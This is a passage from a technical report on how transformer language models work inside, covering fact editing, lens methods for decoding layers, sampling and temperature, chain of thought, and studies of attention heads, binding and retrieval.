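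The input format matters too. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, fail to use that model's early feed-forward layers for recall when given a picture of something instead of its name.

Even within one model, the apparent location of a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to locate the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in the largest GPT-2. The result was layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are single examples, but they make it hard to say that a fact is stored at one particular layer. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that editing can change a fact at layers other than the ones where tracing locates it, so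 a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored either.

Edited facts also behave differently from learned ones. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 to complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa among the model's ten leading candidates appeared at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. In another test, a single edit placing China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity fiftyfold.

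Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with negation. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An edited model should then output "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but not after the same words followed by "not". These are the results for MEMIT, a successor to ROME, on Llama 3 8B:

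| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every dataset, which is too strong given the last row. Some of the errors may reflect a general weakness with negation that editing did not cause. But they got similar results in a second test without negation, which asked edited Qwen2.5 models to judge a statement of the new fact as true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT had a 93.4% success rate when the model only had to output the new answer, but the model judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. Many edits seem to link a name to a word without changing how the model uses the fact elsewhere.

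Training can write new facts into weights more usefully. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained small changes to the weights of compressed Qwen3 and Gemma models, and the models learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. The models could combine facts from separate sentences to reach a conclusion that wasn't in the training text. Changes confined to the early and middle feed-forward layers, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, produced no measurable learning. The researchers suspect that storing a new fact under their limits on weight changes differs from altering an old one. The evidence that recall passes through the subject's last token is much stronger than the evidence that each fact has its own place in the weights.

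### The output matrix

After the last block, the model rescales the final vector to a standard length. The output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, has a row u for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token w is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector h:

z_w = u_w · h

In the "cabinet" example, suppose the row for "are" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the row for "is" is (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0). If we leave out the rescaling, the logits are 1.74 and −1.74. If "are" and "is" were the only candidates, softmax would give "are" a probability of 0.97. Without the feed-forward unit, the logits would be 0.58 and −0.58, and the probability of "are" would be 0.76.

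Each logit is a sum of contributions, because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers added to the residual stream. Here the attention head contributes 0.58 to the logit of "are" and the feed-forward unit contributes 1.16. In a real model, researchers can split a logit in the same way if they hold the rescaling fixed. This split covers only direct contributions, but an early layer may matter mostly because it changes what later layers add.

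### Decoding the intermediate layers

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output matrix before the last layer. This is the logit lens, which an author writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, W_U is the output matrix, and norm is the final rescaling. The result is the set of probabilities the model would output if it stopped at layer l.

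The method assumes that a direction in the vector means the same thing in every layer. This is often false, especially in early layers, and then the output is gibberish. The tuned lens corrects for this by first replacing hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ, where Aₗ and bₗ are trained to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies the tuned lens to four open models. In Pythia-6.9B, the top guess after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses changed by the last layer.

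They call this "guess, then refine", but the guesses may come partly from the lens. If a vector contains little information about the next token, a lens trained to match the final probabilities does best by ranking common tokens first. Gupta and colleagues report checks on the lens that support their interpretation, and they support another finding with an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the permitted answers, such as A to D, rising to the top around the middle of the model, before the model selected one. The researchers then took vectors from a run in which the model classified the sentiment of a text and copied them into a multiple-choice run. The model still answered from A to D when the vectors were copied into early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied into later layers.

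A third method, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models. The lens multiplies hₗ by a matrix that describes how a small change at layer l affects the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. It can therefore reveal words that a vector makes the model more likely to use later, as well as candidates for the next token. In the questions about American state capitals, Zahedi and colleagues could typically read the state at the city's name from layer 7 onward with this lens, but only from layer 22 onward with the logit lens.

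All three lenses describe vectors in single tokens, so they can miss anything that has no one-token name. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. A readable word may also have no effect on the answer, so researchers have to change the vector to find out whether the model uses what a lens shows. In the Dallas question, "Texas" was readable at the last position too, but replacing it there with "California" did not produce "Sacramento". Across all the American pairs, such swaps produced the new state's capital at most 8% of the time.

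### Temperature and sampling

The sampling program can adjust the probabilities before it picks a token. The most common adjustment is temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, this gives:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
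| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature increases the probability of the most probable token, and raising it makes the probabilities more even, but the tokens' ranking stays the same. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and programs usually do this when the temperature is set to zero.

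Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4, but the best continuation of "A" has a probability of 0.3 and the best continuation of "B" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "A" and produces a text with a probability of 0.18, although starting with "B" could have produced one with a probability of 0.36.

Sampling at random has a different weakness. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and even if each is very improbable, together they can be likely enough to spoil a long text. Several methods therefore cut off the tail of the distribution:

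- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it drops the third token in the table at any temperature.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1 and p = 0.9, the first token's 0.67 isn't enough, but the first two reach 0.91, so the method drops the third. Dividing by 0.91 gives the remaining two probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.
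- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the leading token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold at temperature 1 is 0.067 and all three tokens survive. With 0.2, the threshold is 0.133 and the third token goes.

At temperature 2, the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to only 0.81, so nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps all three tokens. Applying nucleus sampling before the temperature would have removed the third token, so the order of the two steps can matter.

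Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and concluded that it gives better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the human ratings for plain temperature sampling, which were a third of the scores. With these included, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, and in only 1 after a correction for multiple comparisons. A new human study by Nguyen and colleagues favoured min-p in some high-temperature settings, but all methods scored worse there than at lower temperatures.

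Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, in base and post-trained versions, on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures. When they gave each method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, min-p generally did no better than the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p led slightly in two models. On this evidence, none of the three ways of cutting the tail is clearly best, and any advantage min-p has is limited to high temperatures, which a user who wants good text has little reason to choose.

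### Generated text as new input

After picking a token, the program appends it to the text and runs the model again, reusing the stored keys and values of the earlier positions. This repeats until the model produces a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The model processes its own output like any other input, so an unlucky draw early in an answer can affect everything after it. The model can prepare for later tokens even though it produces them one at a time. When writing verse, for example, it can choose a rhyme before it starts the line.

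The loop lets a model do longer calculations. In a single pass, information can only move up through the layers, so in a 34-layer model the longest chain of dependent steps runs through 34 blocks. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen that chain. But when the model writes down an intermediate result, the result re-enters at the bottom as an embedding, and every layer can use it. After 100 written tokens, the chain behind the next one can run through as many as 101 × 34 = 3,434 blocks. Writing the result down also gets around the problem Beckmann and Queloz describe, where a head in layer 10 can't read something that an earlier position computed only in layer 20.

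Suppose a prompt describes a ball under one of three cups and then lists 30 swaps. To say immediately where the ball ends up, the model has to work out the combined effect of the swaps within its layers. It can do some of this in parallel, but its number of layers stays fixed however long the list gets. If the model instead writes down the ball's position after each swap, each step requires only the previous position and the next swap. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

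A written token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, far less than a vector of thousands of numbers. The stored keys and values hold much more, but each layer's are available only to the same layer at later positions, except in unusual designs such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An ordinary transformer therefore has to pass intermediate results through the written tokens when a calculation needs more sequential steps than the model has layers.

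Models don't always need the steps they write. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions with an instruction to think step by step. For the 258 it got right, they checked whether a lens ranked the final answer first at any position before the reasoning began. The ranges cover the logit lens and the Jacobian lens:

| Type of question | Answer readable before the reasoning |
|---|---|
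| Recalling one fact | 89–92% |
| Combining two facts | 39–43% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 53–63% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 5–7% |

For the first three types, a plausible wrong answer came first at most 5% of the time. For the ordering puzzles, wrong answers came first more often than right ones (16–20%), so the model apparently found the order only while writing. For the other types, the model may have written some of its reasoning after finding the answer. Zahedi and colleagues didn't change the early answers to see whether the model used them, so the model might still have needed the written steps to reach its final response.

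### Probability and confidence

A token's probability describes only how likely that token is to come next. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of France is", that does not mean it is 60% confident that Paris is the capital of France. The other 40% might go to "the", "located" or "a", all of which can lead to true statements about Paris. A single token can also begin several different answers, as "New" begins both "New York" and "New Delhi".

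The probability of a proposition would have to include every way of expressing it. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and replies "Canberra" with a probability of 0.45, "It's Canberra" with 0.20, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.15 and "Sydney" with 0.20. The three replies naming Canberra add up to 0.80. Researchers can estimate such totals by sampling many replies and grouping those that mean the same thing.

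Even the total measures how often the model would give an answer in a given context, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. A base model continuing a story in which Sydney is the capital should give "Sydney" a high probability. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading token in the table from 0.67 to 0.87, although the model has not changed. After a chain of thought that ends "so the answer must be", the next token may be almost certain because it follows from the text, even if the reasoning was wrong.

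Token probabilities can still be useful evidence of confidence when the format fixes the wording, as in a multiple-choice test. Researchers can test them by checking whether about 80% of the answers with a probability near 0.8 are right. Even then, these probabilities may partly reflect the format. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia's middle layers leaned towards option A regardless of the question.

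Confidence in a proposition and confidence in its negation must also add up to 1. Next-token probabilities after two different prompts don't have to satisfy any such rule. The edited Llama models usually produced the same word after "is" and after "is not", so the two completed sentences contradicted each other.

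## What attention heads do in trained models

In 2019, researchers argued about whether a map of attention weights explains a model's output. Such a map is easy to draw, with a line from each word to the words it attends to and thicker lines for larger weights. If a model classifies a film review as negative and the thickest line leads to "waste", the map appears to explain the classification.

### Attention weights as explanations

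Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested text classifiers, most of them recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and this measure was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also replaced the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the replacements were highest on "was", but the output barely changed. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also edited the weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

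Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument from replacement weights. They objected that those weights came from a separate search for each text rather than from a trained model, and that a prediction can have more than one explanation. On one news dataset, a classifier scored 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned attention, so changing the weights there could hardly matter. They then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. On three of four datasets, a simpler classifier did much worse when guided by the new weights than by the original ones.

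*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute was mostly about simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism, not transformers. But one finding probably applies to transformers too. Jain and Wallace's correlation on film reviews was higher, at about 0.65, in a model that never mixed the vectors of neighbouring words than in the recurrent network, which does mix them. Every attention layer in a transformer also mixes word vectors.

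To find out what a head contributes, researchers now usually change it and measure the effect on the output. In ablation, they disable the head, often by replacing its output with its average over many ordinary texts. (Replacing it with zeros can put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches.) For activation patching, they copy the head's output from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one, and compute

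effect = P(answer | corrupted prompt, patched) − P(answer | corrupted prompt)

Ablation tests whether the model's prediction depends on a head, and patching tests whether the head carries the information that distinguishes two prompts. Either method can miss a head if other heads do the same thing, so experiments often change whole groups of heads at once.

### Copying by induction

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a text contains "waxwing" and later another "w", two heads in different layers can together enable the model to predict "ax", even if the word never appeared in its training data.

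1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "ax" now records that "w" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "w" forms a query that matches positions whose vectors record a preceding "w". It attends to "ax" and raises the logit of "ax".

In this illustration, a match has an invented score of 5 and everything else scores 0:

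| Token | Recorded by the previous-token head | Score for the second "w" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | (nothing) | 0 | 0.007 |
| ax | after "w" | 5 | 0.974 |
| wing | after "ax" | 0 | 0.007 |
| and | after "wing" | 0 | 0.007 |
| w | after "and" | 0 | 0.007 |

The circuit needs two layers, because the key at "ax" must contain information from the position before it. It works on random tokens, so the model does not need to have memorised that "ax" follows "w". Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in 2021 in their two-layer models.

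### A second route for whole words

Copying one token at a time can't explain translation. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens, and none of the tokens match. Feucht and colleagues therefore searched four open models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b) for heads that copy whole words.

Feucht and colleagues used a clean prompt made of random tokens, a name or word of several tokens, a line break, the same random tokens again, and the first token of the word. With "waxwing", the prompt ends in "w" and the model should continue with "ax". In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens fill the first half, so the model has nothing to copy. They patched one head at a time at the last repeated random token, just before the final "w", and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one step later. A head that copies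 only the next token would be carrying "w" at that point. If patching a head makes "ax" more likely, that head may be carrying the whole word.

To find heads that copy single tokens, researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

Few heads were near the top of both rankings. Concept-copying heads (the paper's term for heads that copy whole words) were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The individual effects were tiny. The best concept-copying head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by only 0.0011, about ten times the runner-up's effect. Some heads also raised the probability of the second of several random tokens, but by at most a third as much as the best heads did for real words, so concept-copying heads don't seem to copy just any string.

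The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window", the next token to be copied. Concept heads attend to "ane", because under the causal mask only the last of a word's vectors can contain information about the whole word. Feucht and colleagues measured this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so that weight on an attention sink counts for little. What a head copies correlates only moderately with where it attends (0.63 for token heads and 0.44 for concept heads in Llama-2-7b), and a few heads do both jobs.

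Ablation gives much stronger evidence. Each prompt listed ten words and then began a second list with their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and the model had to supply the last item. Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | much worse | little change |
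| Copying nonsense tokens | little change | much worse |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

English words survive either ablation because the model can copy them by either route. With one-token words the same pattern appeared, but more weakly.

With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it should have repeated. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with a brain injury may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". The models lost much of their ability to copy a text's exact wording but could still reproduce roughly what it meant.

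If concept heads carry meanings, their output should work in another language. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7b with two prompts, one asking for a translation of the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian and the other for a translation of a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had supplied the word's meaning but not the language of the answer. Copying the outputs of a different set, called function vector heads, from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the answer's language to English but kept its meaning.

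Pythia fits this pattern less well. Ablating its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, and its paraphrases were poor. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two routes may not have fully separated because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other three models. In OLMo-2, some of the strongest concept heads scored highly at copying single tokens earlier in training, which hints at this. But the models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

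### Who has what

Copying the right word isn't enough when a text mentions several people and several things. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so adding up the three word vectors gives the same total for both. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider a solution from 1990, in which the network multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. The tensor product of two vectors is a table of all the products of their entries. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

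cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [(1, 0), (0, 1)]

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [(0, 1), (1, 0)]

which are different. McCoy and colleagues found that sums of this form, after a further linear transformation, closely approximate internal vectors in seven language models. They could also use the sums to edit the models. After they moved "clever" from the subject's slot to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

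Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a simpler arrangement in short lists of facts. In one of their passages, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To answer "Which city does Bob live in?", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that the model adds a matching label to the two members of each pair:

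vector at the name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The labels b(k) and c(k) don't depend on the name or country they belong to. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose label matches the label on "Bob".

The labels can't be observed directly, but the difference c(1) − c(0) can be estimated by averaging over many passages. Adding this difference to the vector at the first country and subtracting it from the vector at the second should swap the two labels, so that Alice now lives in Bangkok. The test used LLaMA 30B, and the table gives calibrated accuracy for the original answers:

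| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, so the answers were correct again. Random vectors used in place of the estimated differences had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt also changed the positions while leaving the labels alone. RoPE applies its rotations inside the attention layer, so they could make the model treat "Alice" and "Bob" as if they had swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not finding the country by its distance from the name, although the labels apparently depend on which pair came first. Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they examined, but in one question-answering task the model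 connected the pairs in some other way.

### Retrieval by position, by word and by pointer

Two pairs make an easy test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found three ways in which models retrieve an item:

- By position, the model looks up the group's place in the list, such as second.
- By word (the paper's "lexical" mechanism), it looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
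- By pointer (the "reflexive" mechanism), it uses a reference to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of prompts that separate them:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

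They took the vector at the last position of the other prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the original run. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector contains "second group", "ale" if it contains "Ann", and "pie" if it contains a pointer to "pie".

With 20 groups, retrieval by position dominated only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one, which suggests that the position signal was imprecise there. The word and the pointer gave much more precise signals and could correct for this.

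Whether the word or the pointer helps more depends on the order within a group, because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim, so the word "Tim" is enough to find "tea". The vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later, so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from the vector at "tea". Consistent with this, models in the experiments relied on the pointer when the answer came first in its group and on the word when it came last.

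To distinguish a pointer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. When they copied the vector from just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", because the original prompt contained no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. The model did answer "cod" when they copied the vector from one layer later.

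They then wrote a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups favoured by position, word and pointer respectively. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ varies with p. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights w₂ and w₃ can differ from group to group. With weights fitted to Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. A rule that always picks group p scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The formula predicts averages over 150 interventions, so it may do less well on a single prompt.

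The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the study ran all ten of its tasks on only two of them. Adding a few neutral filler sentences between the groups had little effect. As the filler grew to about 10,000 tokens, retrieval by word weakened, and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

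### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a transformer learns to connect variable names with values. They trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on 17-line programs. In a simplified three-step example, the model is given "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" and must find the value of z. The real programs had chains of up to four steps and included other assignments as distractors.

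The model learned in three phases. At first it had learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, largely by giving the number on the first or second line. This shortcut worked because long chains in the generated programs tended to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose to over 99.9%, including on programs where the shortcut fails.

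To find out how the final model found the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, ran the model on the changed program, and copied internal vectors from that run into the original one. When the answer was not near the top of the program, the number moved along the chain line by line. One head in layer 6 mattered most for the first step. Heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the next two steps, and three heads in layer 11 brought the number to the final position. One head took part in both the second and third steps, so the model does not need a separate head for each.

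They also found separate parts of the vector for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the number part between two programs changed the output as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. The account is less complete for four-step chains, where they could trace the number only through the second step in the patching experiments.

The model kept using its first-line shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, the first layers still moved the number to the final position in over 80% of cases, and the chain-following heads overrode the shortcut only when it would have given the wrong answer. A model can therefore score almost perfectly while getting some of its right answers from a rule based on position rather than the variables. Wu and colleagues trained this model only on toy programs, so chatbots may handle variables differently.

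### Counting the characters in a line

In some tasks, the model has to compute position itself. Many old emails, court rulings and code files start a new line after a fixed number of characters. To predict the line break, a model has to determine how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. Tokens vary in length, so counting tokens isn't enough.

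*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

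Heads in the first layer roughly estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the attention still on the line break depends on how many tokens have passed. At about four characters per token, this gives a character count, which the heads then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads accounted for 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers accounted for 97%.

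The model stores the count as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of the residual stream. (The word "manifold" in the paper's title refers to a space like this curve.) With a single dimension, 150 different counts would have to lie either very close together or very far from zero. A twisting curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct while all the vectors have similar lengths.

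The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the line break. A simplified version needs only two dimensions. Suppose the query for a count of i is an arrow at 3i degrees, and the key for a width of k is an arrow at 3k degrees. If the head's weights turn the query by another 15 degrees, the dot product of the two arrows, each of length 1, is

cos(3(k − i − 5)°)

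which is largest when five characters remain, for lines of any width. This is the same trick as in RoPE, except that the angles come from what the vectors contain and not from the tokens' places in the sequence. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that work in this way. One such head can't distinguish two characters remaining from eight, because both are three away from its peak. The model combines heads that peak at different distances, and a later step compares the result with the length of the likely next word.

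Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Altering the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt changed whether the model started a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake by the model. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks the start of a changed passage in files that compare versions of code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Of 180 other two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were also mostly code symbols. The study does not establish how the model determines the line width when earlier lines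 differ in length.

### How much of this is positional?

No study gives the share of attention-head behaviour that is based on content rather than position across language models as a whole. A single number would not mean much, because the share depends on the prompt as well as the model. In Urrutia and colleagues' test with a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, heads in Gemma 2 mostly acted on content when the question was about a person at the start of the list. Positional behaviour gradually took over as that person moved towards the end.

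For retrieval from lists, the formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They left out some of its terms, fitted the rest again, and measured how similar the predictions were to those of Gemma 2 2B with three items in each group:

| Terms in the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, word and pointer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
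| Position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Word and pointer only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| None (all groups equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Position alone does at least as well as the other two together, but neither comes close to the full formula. "Position" here means a group's place in the list, not its distance in tokens. Adding filler sentences changes every distance, yet moderate amounts of filler did little harm. The model must therefore have recorded the order of the groups in its vectors, and a head that attends to the second group is matching that record. By this report's definitions, this is content-based attention, even though the content is a fact about order. The same is true of the heads that compare a character count with a line width.

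In these experiments, attention heads mostly select positions by what the vectors there contain. The second step of induction, the concept heads, the binding labels and the chain-following heads all work this way, often using information that positional attention put in place. Purely positional attention has a smaller role. It performs the first step of induction, and the rule of answering from line 1 in the variable programs is also positional. Researchers chose many of these tasks because they require matching content, so the balance could be different in ordinary text.

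## What happens when attention or word order is removed

Disabling part of a trained model shows whether that model relies on the part, but not whether a model could have learned the same task without it. To find out, researchers have trained some models with random attention or no attention, and others on text with its words in random order.

### Random attention

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of a small Llama-style transformer. The standard version trains all its weights. Frozen-QK leaves the query and key weights, W_Q and W_K, at their random starting values and trains everything else. Frozen-MLP freezes the feed-forward layers instead. MixiT replaces the attention weights with a fixed table of random numbers, so each position receives the same mixture of positions whatever the text contains.

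| Test | Standard | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity, Wikitext | 2.78 | 3.07 | – | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, Fineweb-edu | 3.05 | 3.16 | – | 4.08 |
| Retrieval | 100% | 97% | 100% | 11% |
| Chained induction | 100% | 97% | 100% | 49% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | – | 92.6% |

In the retrieval test, a model reads up to 30 pairs of random symbols and must then give the partner of one symbol. Chained induction repeats an induction head's step up to 16 times in a row.

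On Wikitext, the log perplexities correspond to perplexities of about 16, 22 and 42. Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive. That description fits Fineweb-edu, where its perplexity is 12% above the standard model's, better than Wikitext, where it is 34% above. Still, it is surprising that a model with random query and key weights comes this close and even forms induction heads.

It can do so because freezing W_Q and W_K does not freeze attention. Leaving aside the scaling and the rotary encoding, the score between positions i and j is xᵢ W xⱼᵀ, where W is the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Training can't change W, but it can change the vectors on either side. Suppose W happens to be

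[(0.5, −1.2), (0.9, 0.3)]

and the vector at the current position is (1, 0). Then xᵢ W is (0.5, −1.2), and an earlier token with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.5. If training moves that token's vector to (0, −1), its score rises to 1.2 with W unchanged. A model with many heads also has many random matrices available, and the weights it does train can amplify the useful heads and ignore the others.

Attention in Frozen-QK therefore still depends on content. If two earlier vectors swap positions, their scores largely move with them, whereas in MixiT the scores stay with the positions. Frozen-QK's results show that a model can mostly do without learned matching, but MixiT's failures show that it needs content-based attention to retrieve items or predict text well. These language models had at most 12 layers and read 256 tokens at a time, so freezing the weights might hurt performance more, or less,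 in a large chatbot.

MixiT can't direct its attention to any particular word, yet it did at least as well as the standard model on reviews. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a model relates words to one another. A model can probably score well just by detecting words like "waste" or "delicious".

Dong and colleagues also had each model memorise 262,144 random pairings worth 9 bits each:

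| Model | Pairings recalled | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 2.25 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 1.13 |
| MixiT | 67% | 2.18 |

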